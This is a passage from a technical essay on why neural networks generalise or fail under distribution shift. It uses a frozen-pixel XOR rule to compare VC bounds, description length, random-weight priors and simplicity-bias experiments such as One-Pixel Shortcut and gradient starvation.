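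The theorem is informative only if F has a finite VC dimension. If g can be any function of k numbers, F's VC dimension is infinite. It can be infinite even if g is restricted to a class with a small VC dimension, as Aaronson and colleagues show with a square wave. Let g(z) be 1 if z rounded down is odd, and 0 if it is even. A class that contains only this g can't shatter a single point, so its VC dimension is 0. But the class of rules g(w·x), where w can be any vector of length 1 in two or more dimensions, has infinite VC dimension.

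Suppose points lie on the first axis at 2, 4, 8 and so on. To give the first three the labels 1, 0 and 1, we can read the labels as the binary fraction 0.101, which is 0.625 in decimal, and make that the first component of w. The products w·x are then 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which round down to 1, 2 and 5. These are odd, even and odd, matching the labels. Each doubling moves the binary point one place to the right, so the next label becomes the last digit before the point. The same method works for any labels and any number of points.

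The square wave causes trouble because it goes up and down infinitely often. Semi-algebraic rules can't do that. Such a rule performs t tests, each of which asks whether some polynomial of degree at most ℓ is positive, and combines the answers with a fixed logical formula. If the polynomials take the k numbers Wx as their inputs, Theorem 8 gives

VC dimension ≤ 2 · (kn + t · binom(k + ℓ, ℓ)) · log₂(12t(ℓ + 1)),

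where binom(k + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of coefficients in each polynomial and kn is the number of entries in W. For fixed k, t and ℓ, the bound is linear in n, whereas a bound that ignored the subspace would grow as n to the power ℓ. No bound can do better than linear, because half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin already have VC dimension n.

The theorem covers ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. In a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, ten tests determine which neurons are active. For each of the 2¹⁰ possible patterns, one further test determines whether the output is positive, so t = 1,034 and ℓ = 1. With 150,528 inputs, the bound on the VC dimension is about 44 million. By the 1989 formula, an error of 1% then requires roughly 370 billion photos. The theorem therefore can't explain why a realistic number of photos is enough, though it does identify the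 kind of shift that does no harm.

### Is a trained network such a rule?

The theorem applies trivially to a fully connected network if we take W to be the first-layer weights and k the number of neurons in that layer. Li and colleagues' fully connected networks had 3,072 or 10,000 neurons in the first layer for 3,072 inputs. With that many neurons, A is normally the whole input space, so the theorem requires the training and test distributions to match completely. The theorem is useful only if the trained weights lie in a much smaller subspace.

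There is some reason to expect that they nearly do because, as described earlier, neurons that start from very small weights cluster around a few directions early in training. But "nearly" is not enough. The harmless leftover green weight that keeps the theorem for sparse rules from applying causes the same problem here. If the true rule uses a single direction w* and the network has learned w* plus that leftover weight, the subspace A contains both vectors and therefore their difference, which points along the green axis. The projection onto A then reveals the pixel's colour in full, so the weight ratio is zero and neither Theorem 5 nor Theorem 6 applies. (This consequence of the definition isn't in the paper.) A version of the theorem that tolerated small weights would need to assume that g changes slowly or that few inputs lie near the decision boundary.

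The true rule may not be a subspace junta with small k either. Li and colleagues' comparison of two sums of squares isn't one for any k below n. If W had fewer than n rows, we could move the input any distance in some direction without changing Wx, but moving far enough in any direction changes the label of some inputs. A convolutional network still learns this rule from a number of examples that doesn't depend on n, so a low-dimensional subspace can't be what makes the rule easy for it. Photos have the same problem, because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame, and a rule that recognises it everywhere has to depend on a great many directions.

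Aaronson and colleagues leave open the problem of finding explicit algorithms that recover the relevant subspace. Their extended theorem also meets Goodman's point about vocabulary only for linear changes of description, so it does not help with replacing x by x XOR y.

### Convolution and the top-left pixel

In a convolutional network, the top-left pixel has no weights of its own that could stay unused. Training changes the filters' green weights even if the corner is always red, so the network loses the protection that unused weights gave. But the training photos presumably contain yellow pixels elsewhere. If the network can't distinguish a yellow corner from a yellow pixel in the middle, these photos protect it instead, by providing the counterexamples that the always-red corner doesn't.

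The argument is exact for an idealised network that applies its filters at every position, treats opposite edges of the photo as adjacent, and averages over all positions at the end. Shifting the photo doesn't change this network's output, so it can't represent the rule "flip the answer if the top-left pixel is yellow".

The network may still fail. If the learned rule and the true rule are both unaffected by shifts, then so is whether they disagree on a photo. By the reasoning behind Theorem 5, the test error then equals the error on the training distribution whenever randomly shifted test photos have the same distribution as randomly shifted training photos. The camera fault violates this condition, because every training photo contains a red pixel somewhere and some test photos may contain none. The rule "flip the answer if no pixel is red" fits all the training data, is unaffected by shifts,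 and fails on those test photos. So there is still a frozen feature, namely whether any pixel is red, but it is no longer tied to a location.

The type of pooling determines how large the weights must be to implement this second rule. A filter that responds only to red, followed by a maximum over all positions, easily detects a single red pixel. If the network averages instead, one pixel contributes 1/50,176 of the result in a 224-by-224 photo. Later weights would have to magnify that contribution about 50,000 times before it could reverse an answer, and nothing drives training that starts from small weights to produce such large ones when the rule x fits the data without them.

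### How padding reveals position

Real convolutional networks rarely join opposite edges of the photo. Engineers usually surround it with a border of zeros, called zero-padding, so that filters can be centred on the outermost pixels. A filter's output can then depend on whether it is near an edge. On an all-white photo with pixel values of 1, a 3-by-3 filter of ones gives 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. Each further layer can carry this information about the edges deeper into the photo.

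In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) measured the position information in two convolutional networks already trained to recognise objects, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They kept the networks' weights fixed and trained a small readout, a single layer of 3-by-3 filters without padding, to turn the internal features into a map of position. One target map increased steadily from left to right, and another was a blob at the centre. Each target was the same for every photo, so a readout could reproduce it only if the features contained information about position.

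The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and target maps on new natural photos, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Input to the readout | Left-to-right map | Central blob |
|---|---|---|
| Raw photo | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw photo, readout with two rings of padding | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| VGG16 features | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| VGG16 features, padding removed | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.93 | 0.94 |

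Photos can give hints about position, such as sky at the top, but the networks did not depend on them. On a plain white image, the left-to-right correlation was 0.87 for VGG16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152. Deeper layers of VGG16 contained more position information, with correlations rising from 0.10 in the first block of layers to 0.66 in the fifth.

Islam and colleagues removed the padding from a network trained with it, so some of the drop in the row without padding could come from that mismatch, which weakens the evidence. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes more firmly that zero-padding drives these networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents them from doing so.

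A readout shows that the features contain the information, but not that the classifier uses it. Convolutional networks can, however, learn to use position when the labels require it. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports that a network with one convolutional layer and a maximum over all positions learned to classify the location of a patch perfectly by using the edges of the image. Padding therefore makes the original XOR rule possible again. A filter can respond to a yellow pixel with zeros above it and to its left, and later layers can flip the answer when it does. This is more complicated than in a fully connected network, where the pixel has its own weights, but not prohibitively so.

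### Vision transformers

A vision transformer gets position as an explicit input. It cuts the photo into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224-by-224 photo. It turns each patch into a list of numbers using the same matrix of weights, then adds a second list, usually learned during training, that identifies the patch's place in the photo. To compute the XOR rule, the network only has to combine "this is the first patch" with "its top-left pixel is yellow".

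Neither of the earlier protections applies cleanly here. The weights on the top-left pixel of the first patch are not left over from initialisation, because the other 195 patches have trained them. The network is not indifferent to shifts either. And within a patch the rotation symmetry returns. If the shared matrix starts with Gaussian weights and the optimiser is plain gradient descent, rotating the pixel values of all patches in the same way makes no difference, so training can't single out individual pixels as such. (Adam, a common choice for transformers, breaks this symmetry.)

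But easy access to position doesn't necessarily make a network more likely to use it. In experiments by Abbe and colleagues on transformers with causal attention, position codes greatly reduced the largest leaks. The inputs were strings of 16 bits, though, and a photo gives a transformer far more ways to combine position with content.

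## Simplicity as description length and as probability under random weights

The rule x is simpler than x XOR y in three exact senses: it uses fewer inputs, has lower degree and depends on fewer directions. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several of the many other measures of simplicity in the literature, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the rule, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. Paren expects these measures to agree in practice, except in carefully constructed cases. Some of them disagree about the red pixel, which is such a case.

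### The price of naming a pixel

The description length of a rule is the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language. If the language is a general-purpose programming language, this is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity. No program can compute it for every rule, but we only need to compare two rules.

To turn a description of x into one of x XOR y, we add an instruction to flip the answer when a certain channel is bright, and name the channel. A small colour photo has 150,528 channels, so naming one takes log₂ 150,528 ≈ 17.2 bits. Suppose the flip instruction takes another 5 bits (the number depends on the language). The description of x XOR y is then about 22.2 bits longer than the description of x.

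A learner could give each rule of length L a weight of 2^(−L), discard the rules that don't fit the data, and predict by a weighted vote of the rest. The XOR rule for the top-left pixel would then have about 1/4,800,000 of the weight of x. But there are 150,528 such rules, one per channel, and together they have 1/32 (about 3.1%) of the weight of x. The number of channels offsets the bits needed to name one, leaving only the 5 bits for the flip. Including rules that flip on several channels at once, at 22.2 bits per channel, raises the total only to about 3.2%.

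Training then removes every XOR rule whose channel varies, which reduces the total weight of these rules further. If a black border keeps a tenth of the channels constant, the remaining single-channel XOR rules together have about 1/320 of the weight of x. If no other rules compete with x, it wins the vote even when the whole border changes colour.

The 17.2 bits also appear in the sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues, where they affect the number of training examples. If d is the VC dimension of the rules on any fixed choice of k features, then allowing all choices of k features out of n gives a class with VC dimension at most

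4d + 10·k·ln n.

For a small colour photo, each additional feature adds about 119 to this bound. But the theorem applies equally to all rules within the limit k, so it favours x over the XOR rule only if k is too small for the XOR rule. In the emerald example, k = 1 allows "green", which depends on one feature, and excludes "grue", which depends on two. If x is a cat detector, it may use most of the photo's channels. The XOR rule then uses at most a few more, and none if x already uses the top-left pixel, although its description is still 22 bits longer than that of x.

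Description length can also favour using a pixel. The instruction "add up all the channels" is shorter than "add up all the channels except number 1", because the second must specify which channel to leave out. Treating one pixel differently from the rest takes extra bits, so a short rule may include the frozen pixel in a large sum, where it has little effect.

Description lengths depend on the programming language. Switching to another language changes every length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. That constant can easily exceed 22 bits, so Goodman's point about vocabulary applies here too. We discuss later whether simplicity in our own language is a reason to believe anything.

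### A bound on mistakes that survives the shift

The weighted vote has a guarantee that doesn't involve probability distributions. Suppose photos arrive one at a time. For each photo, the learner gives the answer with more weight behind it, sees the correct label, and discards every rule that was wrong. Assume also that no description is the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. The rest is a standard argument from the theory of online learning:

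1. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong answer, and the learner discards it. After M mistakes, at most 2^(−M) is left.
2. The learner never discards the true rule f, so at least 2^(−L(f)) is left.
3. Therefore 2^(−L(f)) ≤ 2^(−M), which means that M ≤ L(f).

The learner makes at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the description of the true rule. The proof doesn't require the photos to come from a single distribution, or from any distribution at all. The bound holds even if the learner sees red-pixel photos for a year and yellow-pixel photos afterwards.

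But the bound limits only the total number of mistakes, not when they happen. If the shortest cat detector takes a million bits (a guess) and the learner made a thousand mistakes during training, the bound allows it to get the next 999,000 photos wrong. A sharper version limits future mistakes to log₂(W/w), where W is the total weight of the rules that remain after training and w is the weight of the true rule. If the only remaining rules are x and its XOR variants, this limit is less than 1, so the learner makes no further mistakes. In reality, the remaining rules include every rule that fits the training photos, and nobody knows their total weight.

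A guarantee that covers every sequence cannot rule out an error on the first yellow-pixel photo, because the ordinary and swapped worlds look the same until then. The true rule is 22 bits longer in the swapped world, so the bound allows 22 more mistakes. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for assuming simplicity, but any extra mistakes come immediately after the shift, when they matter most.

The bound also assumes that someone reveals the correct label after each answer. A classifier that gets no feedback after training can repeat the same mistake forever.

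### When more data changes the preferred feature

Gradient descent doesn't list programs and weigh them. It could still behave as though it were looking for short descriptions, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested this idea with a two-part code. Imagine sending someone the labels of N photos that they already have. We first send a model, which takes L bits, and then correct its predictions, which takes −log₂ p bits for a label to which the model gave probability p. The expected total is

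L + N·ℓ,

where ℓ is the model's average cost per label. Plotted against N, each model is a straight line, and an ideal compressor uses whichever line is lowest. It switches from a simple model 1 to a more accurate model 2 when

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

Suppose a digit's colour matches its label 75% of the time, and its shape always does. Encoding each label takes 0.81 bits if the model predicts from colour and none if it predicts from shape. If the shape model takes 1,000 bits more to describe, the compressor switches from colour to shape at about 1,230 photos.

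For the frozen pixel, x and x XOR y both predict every training label perfectly, so their lines are parallel. The line for x is 22.2 bits lower however many photos there are, and an ideal compressor never switches. Let one photo in a hundred have a yellow pixel, in the swapped world, and the lines cross. Using x then costs about 0.08 bits per label, so the XOR rule becomes the better choice after some 275 photos, of which we'd expect only two or three to have a yellow pixel. (These figures follow from the formula but aren't in the paper.)

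Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit is less than 5. In their first scenario, shape always matched the label and colour matched it 75% of the time. In the second, shape matched the label only 85% of the time and colour alone did not help predict it. Each image also contained a watermark, one of 50 random patterns from one of two banks. The bank determined whether red meant a high digit or a low one, so the label was exactly the XOR of colour and bank. To use this rule, a network had to memorise which patterns belonged to which bank.

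The networks switched features as the theory predicts. As the training set grew, they moved from colour to shape in the first scenario, and in the second they came to rely on shape and later switched to the watermarks. A smaller training set can therefore make a network more robust when the complicated feature is the unreliable one. Across all the settings Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sharp switch, but the networks changed gradually, because a real network can use a bit of both features.

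These results are good evidence that the networks trade complexity against accuracy, but weaker evidence that complexity here means description length. Since Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, Marty and colleagues estimated L by training networks on versions of the data where only one feature was informative, and adding up their excess loss before they had learned it. By this measure, a feature has a short description if a network learns it from few examples. So the experiments show that the speed at which a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it uses when both are available. The experiments also used only small fully connected networks.

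A rule can have a short description and still be hard to learn. A parity rule, for example, outputs whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. If the rule uses 10 of 20 bits, there are 184,756 ways to choose them, so naming the right ones takes 17.5 bits, almost exactly as many as naming one channel of a photo. Yet a rule that reads a single channel is about as easy as any rule can be for gradient descent, while parity is a standard hard case. According to Paren, earlier work found that the number of training steps needed to learn the parity of k out of n bits grows roughly like n raised to a power proportional to k.

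In Paren's experiments, transformers handled noisy labels better than fully connected networks but had more trouble learning complicated parities. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and a different training recipe, so architecture may not be the only cause. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples sometimes lowered the transformer's final accuracy. Under the two-part code, more data should favor complicated rules, but the code doesn't account for the time training needs to find them.

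### How often random weights compute a simple rule

Another definition calls a rule simple if a network often computes it when all its weights are drawn at random. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) applies this definition to a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ ways of labelling these combinations. The network can represent nearly all of those labellings.

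In a sample of ten billion random networks, a few functions appeared very often. If every function were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability of about 1/(88.7·r), so the most common one appeared about 1% of the time. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though they had to extrapolate for most of that range.

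The common functions were also simple. To measure this, they wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts roughly how many new patterns a compression program meets. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. This agrees with a general result from algorithmic information theory, that for simple maps from random inputs to outputs, the probability P(f) of an output f satisfies

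P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is an approximate complexity and a and b don't depend on f. The bound doesn't prove that a bias exists, only what form it takes if there is one. It is also only an upper bound, so a function may have a short description and still be very rare.

Lempel–Ziv complexity is nearly the same for our two rules. If x is the first of the seven bits and y the second, the output string for x is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. The string for x XOR y is 32 zeros, 64 ones and 32 zeros, which compresses nearly as well.

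For very wide networks, we can instead calculate how likely a network with random weights is to change its answer when one input is flipped. This is a rough calculation, not a published result. The outputs on two photos are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, so they have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. With one hidden ReLU layer, no biases and inputs of ±1, flipping one of seven inputs changes the answer with probability 22%, and flipping one of 150,528 inputs changes it with probability 0.16%. The XOR rule changes its answer every time. Random weights are therefore strongly biased against XOR in a large photo, where each input has little influence, and only mildly biased against it when there are few inputs. The 0.16% applies to untrained networks, and those that fit a difficult set of labels may have outputs that are closer to zero and easier to reverse.

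Valle Pérez and colleagues also connect random weights to test error. Let P(U) be the probability that a randomly drawn network fits all m training examples. If we keep drawing networks until one fits, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples, the average error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ ( ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ) ) / (m − 1).

For example, if random weights fit 10,000 photos with probability e^(−1,000), the average error is at most 9.6% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to error on the training distribution. P(U) is the total probability of all the functions that fit, including both x and x XOR y, so the bound would be no worse if every network we drew computed the XOR rule.

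### Training or the prior

Networks are usually trained with SGD rather than by drawing random weights until some fit the data, so Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume, informally, that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the weights that give zero training error. Many researchers instead believe that SGD itself is biased toward solutions that generalise, such as those in flat regions of the loss or those with a large margin.

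Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained between ten thousand and a million networks in each experiment and counted how often the networks arrived at each labelling of a test set. They compared these frequencies with the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution that would result from drawing random weights until they fit the training data. They estimated the posterior with a Gaussian-process approximation, which is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images, film reviews and radar data, and for several optimisers. Batch size and choice of optimiser made measurable differences, which Mingard and colleagues consider second-order. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the prior, the distribution of functions under random weights,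 rather than from SGD.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened the prior's bias toward simple functions to see whether training would make up for it. They used ten-layer networks whose activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve. In these networks, making the random weights larger weakens the bias. They trained on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and picking one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test half. Networks with a weight spread of 1 generalised well on simple targets, while those with a spread of 8 did much worse. Neither group did well on very complex targets.

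The less biased networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That isn't enough to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions of complexity K grows like 2^K. With a spread of 1, probability falls at about the same rate, 2^(−K), so all levels of complexity have similar total probability. With a spread of 8, probability falls more slowly, so complex functions have most of the total. The same counting explained why 150,528 XOR rules, each unlikely, together have 1/32 of the weight of x.

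This experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the prior from that of training, because changing the spread of the random weights also changes the weights SGD starts from, and so the path of training. Still, multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data reproduced the main trends in what the trained networks learned, which is hard to explain if SGD is mainly responsible for them.

For frozen features, the evidence better supports an explanation based on training. Izmailov and colleagues' Bayesian average matched ordinary training on clean digits but did much worse on noisy ones, apparently because it kept full-sized random weights on dead pixels. In their 2020 comparison, Mingard and colleagues distinguished functions by their outputs on test images from the same datasets, so two methods could match perfectly on those images and still differ on a yellow pixel. Training explains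 a good deal of what happens to frozen inputs, though the prior may well explain most of ordinary generalisation.

### Measures based on volume, frequency and polynomials

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the simplicity of a particular solution by how much of the surrounding weight space does almost as well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, summarise the main formula. If a region of weight space has its lowest loss at u, then for n training examples the negative logarithm of its posterior weight is approximately

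n·(loss at u) + λ·ln n.

The number λ is called the local learning coefficient. The volume of weights around u whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a broad, flat solution has a small λ. As in the two-part code, the tradeoff can favor a simpler solution when there are few examples and a more accurate one when there are many. If the more accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a λ 50 higher, the tradeoff starts to favor it at about 54,500 examples. Most of the theory concerns Bayesian inference, not SGD.

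How this measure treats the XOR rule depends on how the network implements it. The unused green weights don't affect the loss on red-pixel photos, so changing them doesn't change λ. The formula therefore favors neither of two solutions that differ only in those weights, even if one fails on yellow-pixel photos. An XOR rule that also needs other weights may have a different λ.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, blend two data points in varying proportions, record the network's output for each blend, and fit a polynomial to the outputs. Their effective degree is the sum of the absolute values of the polynomial's coefficients, each multiplied by the degree of its term, averaged over many pairs of points. Across 27 training configurations of an image classifier, it tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better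 than the sharpness of the loss or the size of the weights did. But x and x XOR y have the same effective degree on the training data, because any blend of two red-pixel photos also has a red pixel. The theorem that justifies measuring along these blends assumes the data have a density, which a frozen input rules out.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) compares how strongly CLIP models, which match images with text, respond to coarse patterns in an image and to fine detail. Smoothing one model's activation functions raised the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a higher ratio did better on out-of-distribution tests, while those with a lower ratio resisted direct adversarial attacks better. These are correlations over whole images, and each pixel contributes to both coarse and fine patterns.

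### The measures compared

The table includes sparsity and degree from earlier sections. "None" means that none of the works discussed so far gives a proof.

| Measure of simplicity | XOR rule compared with x | Proof for gradient descent | Proof about OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Longer by 17.2 bits plus the cost of the XOR | None | Mistake bound for an ideal learner that sees each correct label |
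| Number of inputs used | One more for a single changed channel, or equal if x already uses it | Partial, for unrelated inputs in linear networks | Yes, if the inputs that either rule uses keep their distribution |
| Degree | One higher if x doesn't use the pixel | Yes for random features, partial for linear networks | Yes for random features, if the true rule ignores the frozen input |
| Probability under random weights | Much less likely with many inputs, by a rough calculation | None, but experiments show close agreement with SGD | None, only a bound for the training distribution |
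| Local learning coefficient | Equal if only weights on an input frozen at 0 differ | None | None |
| Effective degree | Equal | None | None |
| Coarse versus fine sensitivity | The definition doesn't settle it | None | None, only a correlation in CLIP models |

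## Where the preference for simple rules fails

Most of these measures of simplicity rank x as simpler than x XOR y, but they rank a rule that reads a single pixel as simpler than either. Such a rule uses one input, has degree 1 and can be described in little more than the 17 bits needed to specify a channel, while a cat detector needs much of the photo. If the pixel is red in every training photo of a cat and yellow in every training photo of a dog, the pixel rule also fits the training data. A learner that ignores a frozen pixel because it prefers simple rules should therefore rely on a spurious pixel, and experiments show that neural networks do rely on spurious features.

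### One marked pixel per class

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to make photos useless to anyone who trains a network on them without permission. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, they picked one pixel position and one extreme colour, then changed that pixel to that colour in every training photo of the class. From 1,024 positions and 8 colours, they chose the combination that changed the class's photos most, and most consistently. They repeated this with 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photos.

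| Photos | Network | Trained without marks | Trained with marks | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 15.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 94.1% | 11.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compact vision transformer (CVT-7-4) | 87.5% | 18.2% | 10% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 9.7% | 1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | DenseNet-121 | 75.1% | 11.5% | 1% |

Larger networks did no better. A network with 146 million weights got 18.0% on CIFAR-10 after training on marked photos, and one with 0.37 million got 21.2%. The ImageNet results were still about ten times chance, so those networks learned something besides the marks.

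The objects are still recognizable in the marked photos. A ResNet-18 trained on the unmarked photos classified 99.5% of the marked versions correctly, compared with 99.96% of the originals. Its weights would therefore work very well for the marked photos too, but training on the marked photos produces different weights. Wu and colleagues found that when training accuracy first reached 90%, the weights had moved much less from their initial values on marked photos than on ordinary ones.

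These figures are for a deliberately chosen mark. With a random position and colour for each class, accuracy averaged 50.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Accuracy was 46.2% when the position was fixed but the colour random, and 85.3% when the colour was fixed but the position varied, perhaps because many photos contain pixels of that colour anyway.

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, made the mark harder to find. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photos to 224 by 224 pixels and marked one pixel out of 50,176, varying its position and colour randomly around typical values for the class. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both already trained on ImageNet. Both were nearly perfect on test photos with the right marks and near chance on photos without marks, though ResNet-101 did somewhat better there. Malhotra and Bowers (2019) ran an earlier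 version of the experiment in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*. They kept each class's mark fixed, then swapped the marks between classes at test time, and accuracy fell to zero. The XOR rule would produce the same kind of systematic error, but here it occurs because the pixel was informative in training.

Knowing the objects beforehand did not protect the networks. Malhotra and colleagues first trained VGG-16 on unmarked CIFAR-10 photos until it reached about 90%, then continued training with marks. Accuracy on photos without marks fell almost to chance. They also tried marking only three of the ten classes. The network learned the other seven from the objects, with nearly 90% accuracy, but was worse than chance on the three when their marks were missing. (Presumably it took a missing mark as evidence for one of the other seven classes.)

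A further experiment used marks on only some of the photos in each class. With marks on 90% of the training photos, accuracy on unmarked test photos was around 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained without any marks. Marking 70% of the photos still reduced accuracy. Weight decay protects against dead pixels, but it made the results worse here. It shrinks weights that aren't needed to reduce the training loss, and when photos are marked, these may include the weights for recognising objects.

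### Ignoring a feature that predicts just as well

A pixel mark and the shape of an aeroplane differ in many ways, so these experiments can't isolate simplicity as the cause. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets where they could control how simple each feature was. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

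The simplest feature in Shah and colleagues' datasets is between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five separate regions of the line, so separating them takes four cuts. One dataset has 50 features, one simple and 49 5-slab, and each alone is enough to predict every label. The researchers rotated the data so that no feature coincided with a single input coordinate.

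To measure which features a trained network uses, the researchers replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from a randomly chosen example. This keeps the feature's overall distribution but destroys its connection to the label. The networks did no better than chance when the simple feature was randomized this way. Randomizing all 49 complex features at once didn't change the predictions, and the scores behind them stayed almost the same. When the simple feature was removed before training, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

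Shah and colleagues got the same result with images. They put a handwritten 0 above every photo of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photo of a truck. Four standard convolutional networks relied only on the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy without digits.

Networks can rely on a simpler feature even when it is less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature was ambiguous for 10% of the examples and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every 7-slab feature allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% on test data. The training set was large enough for them to learn the slabs perfectly when the simple feature was absent. The compression account discussed earlier predicts that networks will switch to the more accurate feature with enough data, but these networks had not switched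 with this amount.

The theorem in their paper is about a smaller version of this problem. The first input is the label itself, +1 or −1. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. The remaining d − 2 inputs are Gaussian noise with mean zero. A network with one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons starts from small random weights and trains only its first layer, using the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − label × output). With high probability, after a constant number of steps, the test error is close to zero and each neuron's weights have these sizes:

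- about 2/√k on the first input,
- at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d) on the slab.

The slab's weight is thus smaller by a factor of at least order √d and has hardly changed since the start. This is because, at the first gradient step, the many noise inputs mostly determine which neurons are active, so the gradient on a weight is roughly proportional to the average of the label times the input. This average is 1 for the first input and 0 for the slab, because the slab's −1s and +1s cancel within one class and the other class contributes nothing. A network could use the slab only by combining several neurons, and by the time it might learn to do so, using the first input has already brought the loss nearly to zero.

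### Dependence on a few directions

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a much wider class of datasets. They define a network as having simplicity bias if its output depends almost entirely on a projection of the input onto a few directions, even though another network could classify accurately from the remaining directions.

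Their data have one input that separates the classes with a single cut, at distance γ ≥ 1 on either side of zero. No other input does so alone, but the others together still determine the label. Given the label, all inputs are independent. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, they prove that if training converges (and some technical conditions hold), the learned function is proportional to

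ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁).

In the "rich" regime, where the initial scale of the weights lets neurons change direction during training, the other inputs have no effect, however many there are. In the "lazy" regime, where each weight barely moves, the predicted label provably depends only on x₁ for one particular dataset, if γ is at least 7 and the number of other inputs is large enough.

This is consistent with the maximum-margin principle, because the margin that Morwani and colleagues' network maximises is the smallest score it gives to a correct label, for weights of a fixed total size. A slab needs several neurons, so it provides less score for the same weight. Maximising the distance between the boundary and the examples would give a different result. As Shah and colleagues point out, the boundary farthest from the examples would use every feature, because moving an example across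 it would then require changing many features.

Another experiment used real photos. A frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 converted each photo into 2,048 numbers, and the researchers trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on them. The network was 93.1% accurate on a two-class dataset called b-Imagenette. The researchers then kept each photo's component along only one direction and took the other 2,047 components from a different photo. Accuracy was still 89.9%. When they instead kept the 2,047 components and replaced the one, accuracy was 49.5%.

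This partly answers whether a trained network is close to a subspace junta, at least for a small network trained on another network's features. The small network is not an exact subspace junta, because across four datasets, replacing the supposedly unused directions changed the scores by 25% to 39% on average. Even for an exact subspace junta, the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues would apply only if the few directions it used had the same distribution at test time as in training. For example, a network that relies on background colour fits the definition very well, but fails when the backgrounds change.

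### How one feature starves another

The logistic loss provides a general reason why the first feature learned can keep out the rest. Let m be a photo's score for the correct label. The photo's pull on the weights is then proportional to

p = 1/(1 + e^m).

At a score of 0 the pull is 0.5, and at a score of 5 it is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. A photo that the network already classifies confidently from its mark therefore has almost no effect on the weights that might detect its shape.

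*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it in terms of strength, so that feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2.

A small linear example, simpler than the one in that paper, shows how this happens. Suppose two features have strengths s₁ and s₂ in every photo, so that m = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, and training uses weight decay of strength λ. At the optimum, the photo's pull on each weight balances the decay, which means λw₁ = p·s₁ and λw₂ = p·s₂. The two features then contribute

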